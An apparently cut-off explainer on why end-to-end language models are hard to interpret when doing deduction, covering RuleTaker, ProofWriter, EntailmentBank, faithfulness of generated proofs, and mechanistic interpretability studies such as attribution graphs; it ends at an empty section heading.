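# Why end-to-end language models are argued to be hard to interpret, and the stepwise modular pipelines proposed in response

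## What does it mean for a language model to deduce something end to end?

Deduction means drawing conclusions that must be true if the starting statements are true. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, programs could do this only after someone had translated the facts and rules into logical notation, which was a major obstacle. Around 2020, researchers began to skip the translation. They gave facts and rules in plain English to a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text, and trained it to judge what followed. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained a model this way that reached 99% accuracy on program-generated puzzles.

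An end-to-end network takes in a whole problem and puts out a whole answer, with no separately built parts in between. It is convenient to train because it needs only problems and their answers, not the steps connecting them. But it also produces no intermediate steps for a person to inspect. By 2022 several groups had proposed dividing the work between a module that draws a single conclusion from a few sentences and a separate controller that decides which sentences to combine next, though whether this division helps is disputed.

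### Two senses of "at once"

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. To produce text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Producing a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs, and the input to each run includes the earlier output.

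Jurafsky and Martin explain that encoders turn text into lists of numbers rather than writing text, and that people usually train them further to label their input. Clark and colleagues used an encoder called RoBERTa, which read the premises and the question and returned a single number. A number above zero counted as "true".

So when somebody says that a model does a deduction "at once", they may mean either of two things.

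Deducing something end to end may mean producing the answer in a single run of the network. Any reasoning then happens inside the network's layers, and only the answer comes out. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that one run can do a vast amount of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence, where each operation waits for the result of the one before. A longer sequence has to pass through written text. They calculated upper limits of 4,490 elementary operations in sequence for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models they examined and 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a related measure has grown only slowly in recent years among models whose weights anyone can download.

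Or they may mean single-shot generation, in which the model receives the problem once and writes the whole proof in one uninterrupted run. This takes many passes through the model, one for each token, and later lines can build on earlier ones. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) contrasts this with stepwise generation, where the model receives the problem and the proof so far and writes only the next step. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) presents a model of each kind. The "all-at-once" model wrote the answer and the full proof in one go. The "iterative" model wrote one conclusion, added it to the premises and ran again, until nothing new followed.

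A language model that answers in a single pass gives no proof, while one that generates a whole proof in a single shot lets readers see every line. Doubts about such a proof must therefore have a different basis.

### A proof about Anne

Suppose a system receives five sentences:

1. Anne is kind.
2. Kind people are nice.
3. Nice people are happy.
4. Anne is young.
5. Young people are loud.

These are the premises, which the system has to take as true whatever its training text may have contained about young people. The goal, which some papers call the hypothesis, is the statement to prove, in this case "Anne is happy".

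The proof takes two steps. Sentences 1 and 2 imply "Anne is nice". That conclusion and sentence 3 imply "Anne is happy". The proof does not use sentences 4 and 5, and researchers call unneeded premises like these distractors.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, turn this into definitions. A step is a pair ⟨*s*, *i*⟩, where *s* is a set of statements and *i* is the one statement drawn from them. A trace is a pair ⟨*C*, *T*⟩, where *C* is the set of premises and *T* is a sequence of steps. The trace is connected if every statement that a step uses either belongs to *C* or is the conclusion of an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and, in each step, *i* follows logically from *s*. For Anne, *C* holds the five sentences and *T* is:

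- ⟨{1, 2}, "Anne is nice"⟩
- ⟨{"Anne is nice", 3}, "Anne is happy"⟩

If the two steps are swapped, each is still valid on its own, but the trace is no longer connected because it uses "Anne is nice" before that has been established.

Sentences 4 and 5 together imply "Anne is loud". This step is valid but useless, because no chain of deductions leads from Anne being loud to Anne being happy. A system can produce any number of such steps without getting closer to the goal.

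A worse case is a step that concludes "Anne is happy" from sentences 1 and 5 alone. A valid conclusion must follow from the premises the step cites, and this one does not follow from Anne being kind and young people being loud. Yet it is true given all five premises, so a grader who reads only the last line will mark it correct. Real models make this kind of mistake. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 steps from flawed proofs that their single-shot model had written. In 47% of the failures, the conclusion did not follow from the step's premises, and the model was using information from elsewhere in its input.

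The same proof can also take the shape of a tree. Sentences 1, 2 and 3 are the leaves, "Anne is nice" is an inner node and "Anne is happy" is the root. In an entailment tree, as Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, define it, the statements directly below each conclusion entail it, from which it follows that the leaves together entail the root. A language model can write only a line of text, so Dalvi and colleagues flatten the tree, with "&" for "and" and an arrow for "entails". Anne's proof becomes:

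`sent1 & sent2 -> int1: Anne is nice; int1 & sent3 -> hypot`

Here "int1" labels the intermediate conclusion and "hypot" labels the goal.

### Puzzles by program and trees by hand

The Anne example imitates RuleTaker, the set of puzzles Clark and colleagues made for their 2020 experiment. Their program randomly generated up to sixteen facts and nine rules in a logical notation and worked out everything that followed from them. It used some of those conclusions as questions with the answer "true", and unprovable statements and negated conclusions as questions with the answer "false". It put everything into English with templates such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind." The words come from short fixed lists, which include "Anne", "kind", "nice" and "young" but not "happy" or "loud". Another group of puzzles is about animals that chase, eat and visit one another.

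The five datasets have 100,000 questions each and differ in how deep the reasoning may go. At depth 0, the answer is one of the premises. Whether Anne is happy would be a depth-2 question, and the hardest questions have depth 5. True and false answers are equally common, so guessing scores 50%.

RuleTaker makes the closed-world assumption, under which any statement that the premises do not prove counts as false. The five sentences about Anne do not prove "Anne is rich", so it counts as false. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes conflicts with ordinary understanding. Given only the rule that a car without gas is not working, their model will conclude that the car is not working, because nothing proves that it has gas. Tafjord and colleagues therefore included two versions of the puzzles in the ProofWriter dataset, one with the closed-world assumption and one that allows a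 third answer, "Unknown". They also included every possible proof for each provable question, more than 3,000 for some depth-5 questions, so that a program can check a model's proof without a human judge.

The puzzles' language is stilted, so Clark and colleagues paid people to reword some of them. This produced a further set of 40,000 questions, with sentences like "Alan is on the young side, but rough." The rewording also made the logic less strict. Solving one puzzle requires inferring from Charlie's green teeth that Charlie is green, which Clark and colleagues admit does not strictly follow.

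EntailmentBank, a dataset by Dalvi and colleagues, contains 1,840 entailment trees that three trained students wrote by hand for questions from school science tests, such as why astronauts need oxygen in their spacesuit backpacks. For each question, the students had the correct answer and a pool of science facts. They picked the facts that the explanation needed and wrote intermediate conclusions leading to a sentence that stated the answer. A typical step combines the fact that a mirror is a kind of reflective object with the fact that reflective objects reflect light waves, and concludes that a mirror reflects light waves. A tree took about 20 minutes to write and review. The trees contain 5,881 steps in total, an average of 3.2 per tree; half have only one or two steps, and the longest have 17.

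The annotators accepted a step if its conclusion was one that "a person would typically infer" from the premises, which is a looser standard than formal logic. Yang and colleagues note that this standard is fuzzy. Two careful readers can therefore disagree about whether a step is valid, which cannot happen with a RuleTaker puzzle.

The dataset has three tasks. In the easiest, the model receives exactly the facts used in the reference tree and has to arrange them and write the intermediate conclusions. This is like solving Anne's puzzle with sentences 4 and 5 already removed. In the second, the model also receives 15 to 20 distractors. In the hardest, it has to find the facts in the whole collection.

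EntailmentBank's automatic scoring can penalize a sound proof because it compares the model's tree with the single tree that the annotator wrote. A proof that derived "Anne is happy" from sentences 1, 2 and 3 in one step would fail if the annotator had used two. When Dalvi and colleagues checked 50 of their model's trees by hand on the easiest task, they accepted 58%, whereas the automatic comparison accepted about 36%. Scores on EntailmentBank therefore tend to understate how many trees are sound. Results on RuleTaker also may not carry over to EntailmentBank. Yang and colleagues noted in 2022 that stepwise methods had shown an advantage on the synthetic puzzles but not on the human-written trees.

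### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Even a good proof presented with an answer may not explain how the system reached that answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for a strict distinction between "plausible" and "faithful" explanations, terms that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

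Suppose a model has learned from its training puzzles to answer "true" whenever a question mentions Anne. Asked whether Anne is happy, it answers "true" and then writes the two-step proof. Both steps are valid and would convince a reader, but the answer did not depend on them, so the proof is a post hoc (after-the-fact) explanation. Conversely, if a model jumps from sentences 1 and 5 to "Anne is happy" and shows that jump, its explanation is faithful even though its reasoning is bad.

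Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the program decided. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to how the program decided. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, so it can't test for faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights wouldn't show how the system decided.

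They are just as wary of systems that their builders call interpretable by design. They think this claim should be tested like any other, and their warning applies to the modular pipelines of 2022. Creswell and Shanahan, for instance, call a system faithful if its computations mirror the definition of logical validity. That is a stricter use of the word, and it combines two properties that the Anne example separates.

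Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is very useful. An explanation only approximates what the model did, so on some inputs it will differ from the real process. A critic can always find such an input, so every method fails an all-or-nothing test. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

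The case against end-to-end models consists of three complaints. First, Creswell and Shanahan object that the assumptions and intermediate steps behind an answer are hidden from the user. Second, the answer need not depend on the explanation that comes with it, because a model with access to all the premises may use more of them than its proof shows (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022, *FaiRR*). Third, nothing forces each step to be valid. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attribute this in *METGEN* to the lack of any explicit constraint on single steps when one model generates the whole tree.

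## What stays hidden when a model answers in a single pass?

A model that answers in a single pass returns only "true" when asked whether Anne is happy. The answer is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model used sentences 1, 2 and 3, or whether it inferred "Anne is nice" as an intermediate step.

Creswell and Shanahan object to single-pass answers on practical grounds. A user can verify the answer only by working out the proof independently. When the answer is wrong, a developer has no intermediate steps to check for the error. Neither can tell whether the model relied on the premises or on associations from its training text. Asked whether Anne is nice, a model might answer "true" because it combined "Anne is kind" with "Kind people are nice", or because "kind" and "nice" often occur together in writing. These two methods would give different answers only if the premises went against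 common belief. Creswell and Shanahan worry about this partly because internet text contains biases, which a model may reproduce while appearing to reason from the evidence it was given.

Bostrom and colleagues write that language models fine-tuned end to end to label statements have no notion of step-by-step deduction. Creswell and Shanahan more cautiously say only that the steps, "insofar as these exist", are hidden. Better instruments might reveal hidden steps, but they could not recover a proof from a model that takes no steps.

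### Right answers by the wrong method

None of this would matter much if the answers were reliably right, and the RuleTaker experiment seemed to show that they could be. Its random puzzles used arbitrary rules such as "Kind people are green", so a model could not rely on prior beliefs to solve them. After training on questions up to depth 3, Clark and colleagues' model scored 98.8% at depth 4 and 97.6% at depth 5, where the proofs were longer than any it had trained on, so it seemed to have learned a general method.

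A model trained only up to depth 2 did worse, scoring 71.1% at depth 3 and 37.2% at depth 5, which is worse than guessing. The closed-world assumption probably explains this, because a model that misses a long proof will call the statement false and its negation true, and both answers are wrong. Clark and colleagues claimed only that their models reproduce the answers of a formal reasoner, and they left open whether the models were "reasoning".

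Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) took up that open question in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They invented SimpleLogic, a set of puzzles even simpler than RuleTaker. Each puzzle has facts, such as "Alice is smart", rules, such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and one statement to judge. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and its proof is at most six steps deep.

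The model was BERT, an encoder similar to Clark and colleagues' RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT has enough capacity to solve the puzzles. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer parsed the text and each later layer carried out one round of forward chaining, which means reasoning from the premises towards the goal. This network solved every puzzle up to depth 10, so lack of capacity could not explain any failure by a trained BERT on SimpleLogic.

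Zhang and colleagues generated training puzzles with two methods. In Rule-Priority sampling, a program picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements are true. In Label-Priority sampling, it first sets which statements will be true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, and the logic is the same in both cases. Picking evenly from all possible puzzles would not have worked, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The researchers made 560,000 puzzles with each method, set some aside for testing and trained a separate BERT on each collection. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, at four proof depths.

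| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Each model was nearly perfect on puzzles from its own source and much worse on the other kind. In the last row, the model did better on six-step problems than on two-step ones, and it is hard to see how a step-by-step method could produce that pattern. Training on a mixture of both kinds produced near-perfect scores on that mixture. But when Zhang and colleagues adjusted Label-Priority sampling slightly, so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

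They attribute this to BERT having learned to use statistical features, which are properties of a puzzle that correlate with the answer without proving it. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements in puzzles with many rules are more often true. About half of the Rule-Priority puzzles with 38 rules had the answer "true", compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model could therefore do quite well by counting the rules and ignoring their content.

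To check whether BERT was doing this, they built a version of the Rule-Priority collection in which, for each number of rules up to 80, half the answers were "true" and half were "false". At depth 6, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on these balanced puzzles. A new model trained on them reached 68.1% on Label-Priority puzzles at depth 6, compared with 57.3% before. So rule counting was part of the problem, but most of the gap remained after it was removed.

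Other features remain, such as the number of facts and the average rule length, and they are stronger in combination. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many puzzles they would have to generate to balance the answers for a single setting of these features. For puzzles with exactly 15 facts, they would need 5.5 times as many as in the original collection. Fixing the average rule length as well raised this to 20 times, and fixing the number of rules too raised it to 55.6 times. They conclude that nobody can remove all such features from the data.

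They also conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, which may be too sweeping. The Rule-Priority model still scored 90.4% on unfamiliar four-step puzzles, so it may have learned a method that works on short proofs and relied on statistics for longer ones. BERT is also tiny by 2026 standards, and the experiment can't show what much larger models do. But the link between rules and answers comes from logic, so any model that learns from answers alone can reduce its errors by exploiting that link.

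This matters for the transparency complaint because a test score of 99% did not reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues found it because they had a second way of making puzzles and a program that gave the correct answer to every puzzle. Someone with a single real question has neither, so they can't check the model in this way.

### Building a readable system or reading the one that exists

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should design models for medicine and criminal justice to be interpretable from the start. In her view, trying to explain a black box after building it is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. The modular pipelines of 2022 follow her advice only in part. A reader can inspect the sentences that pass between the modules, but each module is itself a neural network.

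The main reply to the transparency complaint is that a developer can record every number a network computes in a single pass. Working out what those numbers mean is difficult, and the field that attempts it is called mechanistic interpretability.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging" as a goal for interpretability. A second system would take the full computational record of an AI system and list what the AI judges to be true, how confident it is in each judgment, and what its goals are. (Chalmers allows that machines may "judge" only in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind.) An extension, reason logging, would link each judgment to the earlier ones that led to it. For Anne's puzzle, the log would have an entry for "Anne is nice", with links back to sentences 1 and 2. This is roughly the trace that Creswell and Shanahan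 want a system to provide.

A list of active concepts would not show what a model had judged, because "Anne" and "happy" would be active whether it judged that Anne was happy or that she wasn't. Chalmers also distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a pattern of activity stands for something. The first is information, meaning that the pattern appears when the thing is present. The second is use, meaning that changing the pattern changes what the system does in a way that fits what the pattern stands for. A convincing account of how a model reached its answer needs both, because a pattern can carry information that the network never uses.

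### Looking for the proof inside

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for proofs in a network's attention, the weights that set how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. If a model uses "Kind people are nice" to answer a question, its attention to that sentence might show it.

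They tested LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ProofWriter puzzles. They reduced its attention to a few numbers per premise and fed these to a simple classifier, called a probe. The probe first had to pick out the premises that belonged to the proof. Then, given the right premises, it had to identify each one's position in the proof tree. A score of 0 means the probe did no better than it would on a network with random weights, and 100 is perfect.

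After fine-tuning, LLaMA answered every test question correctly. The probe scored 48 at picking out the relevant premises when the puzzle had four premises, but only 17 when it had 24. It was much better at placing the right premises in the tree, scoring between 89 and 96 across that range. So in the larger puzzles, the researchers could not reliably tell which premises a perfectly accurate model had used, which is the first thing a user would want to know. The model may well have singled them out in a way that the simplified attention numbers did not capture.

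The probe also detected the relevant premises by the second layer and their arrangement in the middle layers, which fits the idea that the network selects premises first and reasons afterwards. Hou and colleagues recognize that this is evidence that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it. They tested for use only in GPT-2, an older model that they had fine-tuned to find, for example, the third-smallest number in a list. Attention in each layer is split among several units called heads. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most sharply on numbers of a particular size cut accuracy badly, while removing 40% of those that focused on position in the list made little difference. They ran no such test on the deduction puzzles, and they kept only puzzles with proofs of at most one step, which would exclude Anne's two-step proof.

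Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, got much further with a much smaller network, which had six layers and 1.2 million parameters. The network received a shuffled list of the links between 16 numbered points in a tree, along with the root and a goal at the tip of a branch, and had to write out the path from one to the other. It had to work out which branch led to the goal in a single pass, before writing the first move. It found the whole path for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that it had not seen in training.

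The researchers found that it used backward chaining, working from the goal back to the start. In Anne's case, it would start from "Anne is happy", look for what would make her happy, and continue back to a given fact. The network's first layer joined the two ends of each link. Each of the other five layers could then move one link further back from the goal. Zhang and colleagues had built a network by hand that reasoned one step per layer, and training produced a similar network here, except that it reasoned in the opposite direction.

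Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with a method called causal scrubbing. If the third layer finds the point two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same point in that position. When the researchers swapped these outputs between trees, the network performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five links, which is strong evidence for the account.

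For paths too long to fit into five layers, the network computed other stretches of the path in parallel, stored them at tokens that were no longer needed, and joined the pieces together. Overwriting the stored pieces had little or no effect on paths of up to five links but a clear effect on longer ones. When these methods fell short, the network also used a heuristic that favored possible next points that weren't dead ends.

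This disproves the strongest version of the complaint, because a network can take real steps in a single pass and researchers can identify them. But it also supports Zhang and colleagues' suspicion, because the same network followed a sound method on short problems and relied partly on guesswork for long ones, and its output looked the same either way. Finding this out took a lot of work, even though Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only one skill, in a network that has no other, and only for link lists in one particular order. They say it is unclear whether large language models work in a similar way.

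### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known attempt to find out how a commercial model reaches its answers is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin.

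It is hard to tell from single neurons which of these happened, because a typical neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers instead train a substitute for part of the network, made of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a given text, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer. They then prune it to the most important parts.

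The graph for the Dallas question contained the two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". These results are evidence of use in Chalmers' sense, and they are hard to explain unless the model's answer depended on an intermediate representation of the state.

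The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, a memorized shortcut that operated alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms of this kind for almost every text they examined. So even on a single question, a model may be both reasoning and remembering.

Researchers from several other organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. But the method has serious gaps. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model by running it on its own, using a set of texts that left out the easiest predictions. The substitute's most likely next word matched the original model's only 50% of the time. To study a particular text, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly,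 but nobody can interpret these terms.

The original graphs also show what information attention moves from one word to another, but not why it moves. That is a large omission for a puzzle like Anne's, where the hard part is choosing which sentences to bring together. The Dallas question doesn't test this kind of choice, since both facts came from the model's training rather than the text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns and include them in the graphs.

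### How much can anyone read?

Research in 2026 has added detail but no consensus. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) covers work on questions that need several facts in succession, and describes a staged process in which the network computes intermediate results and transforms them layer by layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps line up with the layers this way, and investigates why models fail on combined questions when they can answer each part. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), even two-step reasoning remains fragile. The paper attributes success to the network representing the same entity in compatible ways in both steps. It traces failure to upper layers that have specialized in converting representations and don't carry out the second step.

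*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, raises doubts about the kind of substitute that Anthropic used. In tests on a small artificial network whose true workings are known, the substitute sometimes turned a chain of several steps into a sum of direct, one-step connections. It still gave the right outputs, but it hid how the network had reached them. The pressure to keep few features active makes the graphs readable, but it can also encourage this error. The paper reports preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models, where two types of substitute sometimes led to very different accounts of the same behavior.

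The evidence for the Texas step still holds, because the researchers confirmed the step by intervening in Claude itself. If anything, the shortcut is in doubt, because such a distortion would look like a direct link from Dallas to Austin. For the same reason, a graph with no intermediate steps is weak evidence that a model took none.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of a model's deductions that researchers can now explain. The closest is Lindsey and colleagues' rough estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. Those texts ranged from rhyming poems to arithmetic, so the estimate isn't specific to deduction. The researchers also chose the texts themselves and say that even their successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person needs one or two hours to understand a typical graph, plus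 more time to confirm it by experiment. For now, the method is a research tool that someone who just wants to check an answer can't use.

Each technique falls short of Chalmers' log. Probes usually test for one statement at a time, and training them requires knowing when the statement is true. They work for beliefs, but it is less clear that they work for goals. Features can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but they mostly correspond to concepts, not complete statements such as "Anne is nice". A written chain of thought consists of complete statements, but it is often unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning. Chalmers cites some early progress on joining concepts into statements, including probes that recover facts like "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activity. He expects the whole project to take decades.

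## Why might a proof written by the same model fail to explain its answer?

Some models write a proof along with the answer, so a reader can inspect every line, but two complaints still apply to them. First, the answer may not depend on the proof, and a conclusion within the proof may not depend on the premises cited for it. Second, training does not specifically check that each step is valid. Researchers directed both complaints mainly at EntailmentWriter and ProofWriter, two systems largely from the Allen Institute for AI.

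### How the two systems write proofs

Both systems are fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google language model that takes in one text and writes another. The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters.

Dalvi and colleagues trained EntailmentWriter on their hand-written trees of science facts. It takes a question, the correct answer, a sentence combining the two (the goal) and a numbered list of facts. It outputs the flattened tree, which starts from the given facts and ends with "-> hypot". Because "hypot" stands for the goal, the model never has to write out the last conclusion and can finish a proof of anything by writing that label, whatever premises come before it.

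EntailmentWriter receives the answer as part of its input rather than working it out, so its trees are after-the-fact explanations by design. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to show how an answer follows from known facts, which doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it. The problem arises when someone presents such a tree as an account of how a system reached its answer.

ProofWriter does have to find the answer. Its all-at-once version receives the question and the premises, and Tafjord and colleagues trained it to write the answer first. For Anne's puzzle, the output would look roughly like this:

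`answer = True; proof = # sent3@int1 # sent2@int2 sent1; with int1: Anne is happy; int2: Anne is nice`

Each "#" introduces a rule, a label for its conclusion, and whatever satisfies the rule's condition. The string therefore begins with the last step of the proof and works back to the given facts. The wording of the conclusions comes at the end.

The iterative version adds one conclusion at a time to the premises and never receives the question. Its input is the list of premises and a request for one inference, and it writes the labels of the supporting premises after each conclusion. When nothing new follows, it writes "None", and a program searches the list for the goal. The answer is "true" if the program finds the goal, "false" if it finds the goal's negation, and otherwise "Unknown" in the version of the puzzles that allows it.

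To train this version, Tafjord and colleagues split each puzzle into single inferences. A puzzle with three possible conclusions became four training examples. The first had only the original premises, and each later one included one more conclusion. The correct output for the last was "None", because no conclusions were left to draw.

### What each output can depend on

In a dependency diagram, an arrow runs from each piece of information to everything that depends on it. If Anne's proof explained the answer, arrows would run from sentences 1 and 2 to "Anne is nice", from "Anne is nice" and sentence 3 to "Anne is happy", and from "Anne is happy" to "true". Sentences 4 and 5 would have no arrows, and no arrow would lead from the question straight to the answer. The real systems allow many more arrows than this.

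| System | What it produces, in order | What this can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | Steps of the tree | The question, the correct answer, the goal, every premise and the steps so far |
| ProofWriter, all at once | Answer | The question and every premise |
| | Proof | The question, every premise and the answer |
| ProofWriter, iterative | One conclusion | Every premise and all earlier conclusions |
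| | Labels of the premises behind it | The same, plus the new conclusion |
| | Answer, found by a program | The question and the list of conclusions |

In the all-at-once version, the model writes its answer, such as "True", before the first symbol of the proof, so the written proof can't have influenced the answer. The network may still have worked through the same steps internally before answering. Tafjord and colleagues themselves describe these proofs as post hoc.

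Having the model write the proof before the answer would only partly solve this problem. Creswell and Shanahan extended EntailmentWriter to write a tree and then an answer. The answer could then depend on the tree, as it can on a chain of thought, but the model could also ignore the tree and answer directly from the question and premises. Finding out whether it uses the tree requires an experiment.

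The iterative version of ProofWriter is harder to classify. Tafjord and colleagues call its proofs faithful because they consist of inferences that the model made. Creswell and Shanahan, who criticize most earlier systems, also credit ProofWriter with valid reasoning. Sanyal and colleagues disagree. The answer does depend on the conclusions, because a program finds it by searching for matching text. But the model can use every premise in the list to reach each conclusion, so the conclusion need not depend on the few premises that the model cites.

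### Right answers with wrong proofs

Tafjord and colleagues trained the all-at-once model on puzzles up to depth 3 and tested it on deeper ones, with "Unknown" as a possible answer. They designed the test to study longer proofs, but it also bears on the link between answer and proof. At depth 5, the model answered 93.7% of the questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1%. A smaller T5, with 770 million parameters, answered more questions correctly (98.9%) but gave correct proofs for fewer (24.4%), which would be very odd if the answers came from the proofs.

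Tafjord and colleagues also checked each proof step by giving the same model only the premises that the step cited and asking whether the conclusion followed. At depth 5, only 16.4% of the questions had a correct proof that passed this check at every step, and more than half of the correct proofs failed at least one step. They attribute these failures to intermediate steps where the model cited the right premises but wrote down the wrong conclusion, though its final answer was usually still right.

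The gap between answers and proofs does not mean that the model was guessing, because a proof is easier to get wrong. An answer is one of three words, while a depth-5 proof is a long string that fails if a single label is wrong. The gap also nearly disappeared when the 11-billion-parameter model was trained on puzzles up to depth 5. It then proved 91.4% of the depth-5 questions, and almost all of those proofs passed the step-by-step check. So the experiment shows that this model did not need a correct written proof to answer correctly. It can't show the same for a language model that reasons in writing before it answers, because that model's answer can depend on the text.

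The iterative version had a smaller gap between correct answers and correct proofs. At depth 5, it answered 98.8% of the questions correctly and produced correct proofs for 86.4%. Its program can answer "true" or "false" only after finding the goal or its negation among the conclusions, so in roughly one question in eight the model had derived the right statement but the proof assembled from its steps was wrong.

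### Conclusions that draw on more than they cite

Sanyal and colleagues begin their explanation of such failures with the order in which the model writes. At each step, the iterative model writes its conclusion before the premises behind it, just as the all-at-once model writes its answer before the whole proof. A model could therefore conclude that Anne is happy from sentences 1, 2 and 3 but then cite sentences 1 and 5.

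EntailmentWriter makes mistakes like this. Hong and colleagues had three students judge 100 steps from trees written by a 770-million-parameter version given distractors in its input. In 17% of the steps, the conclusion used knowledge missing from the cited premises, and citing one more sentence from the input would have made the step correct. The missing knowledge may have come from that uncited sentence, or from what T5 had already learned about planets and mirrors from its original training text.

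Changing the sentences that a proof does not cite can show whether the conclusion depends on them. Sanyal and colleagues did this with the iterative ProofWriter, on puzzles whose characters they had given names that do not occur in its training puzzles. They picked puzzles the model had got wrong, deleted every sentence the inference did not need, and then restored the deleted sentences in stages.

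In one case, the two necessary sentences were "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue." Given only these, the model correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When the researchers added "Steve is blue," it concluded "Dave is quiet," although none of the inputs mentioned Dave, and cited the same two sentences as before. With two more sentences in the input, it again concluded that Dave is quiet, but now cited the sentence about Steve.

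The mistake could also spread, because each conclusion becomes a premise for the next round. After "Dave is quiet" was added to the full puzzle, the model's next conclusion was "Dave is not a cat." It cited "Dave is quiet" and a rule that quiet people are cold as support.

The first two runs with Chris are the most informative part of the probe because their proofs cited the same premises but reached different conclusions. The sentence about Steve must have caused the difference, although the proof left it out. A reader of that proof could not tell why Dave was in it.

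The probe is weaker evidence for the suspicion that the model uses facts from other premises without showing it. The name Dave couldn't have come from the input, but it belongs to a character in the original ProofWriter puzzles, so the model probably used a name it had learned in training when the input became more complicated. It learned this tendency from a narrow set of puzzles, and a model trained on more varied text might not have it.

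Sanyal and colleagues conclude that ProofWriter can't reliably select premises and then reason from them when there are many sentences. They chose their cases from known failures, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Overall, ProofWriter gave correct answers and proofs for 88.4% of the questions with new names, compared with 99.7% with the original names. In half of the 50 errors they reviewed, the model had stopped too early, which leaves a proof unfinished without making any step false. About 30% were wrong inferences, and the rest were garbled or invented output.

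One of the only three published cases is not a clean comparison. The short version included "Bob is smart" and "Bob is young", and the model correctly applied a rule that smart, young things are nice. The longer version added other sentences but left out "Bob is young". The model still concluded that Bob is nice, and it cited a sentence 16 when the list had only eleven sentences. This failure can't be attributed entirely to the extra sentences, because a necessary one was missing.

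### Training that rewards likely text

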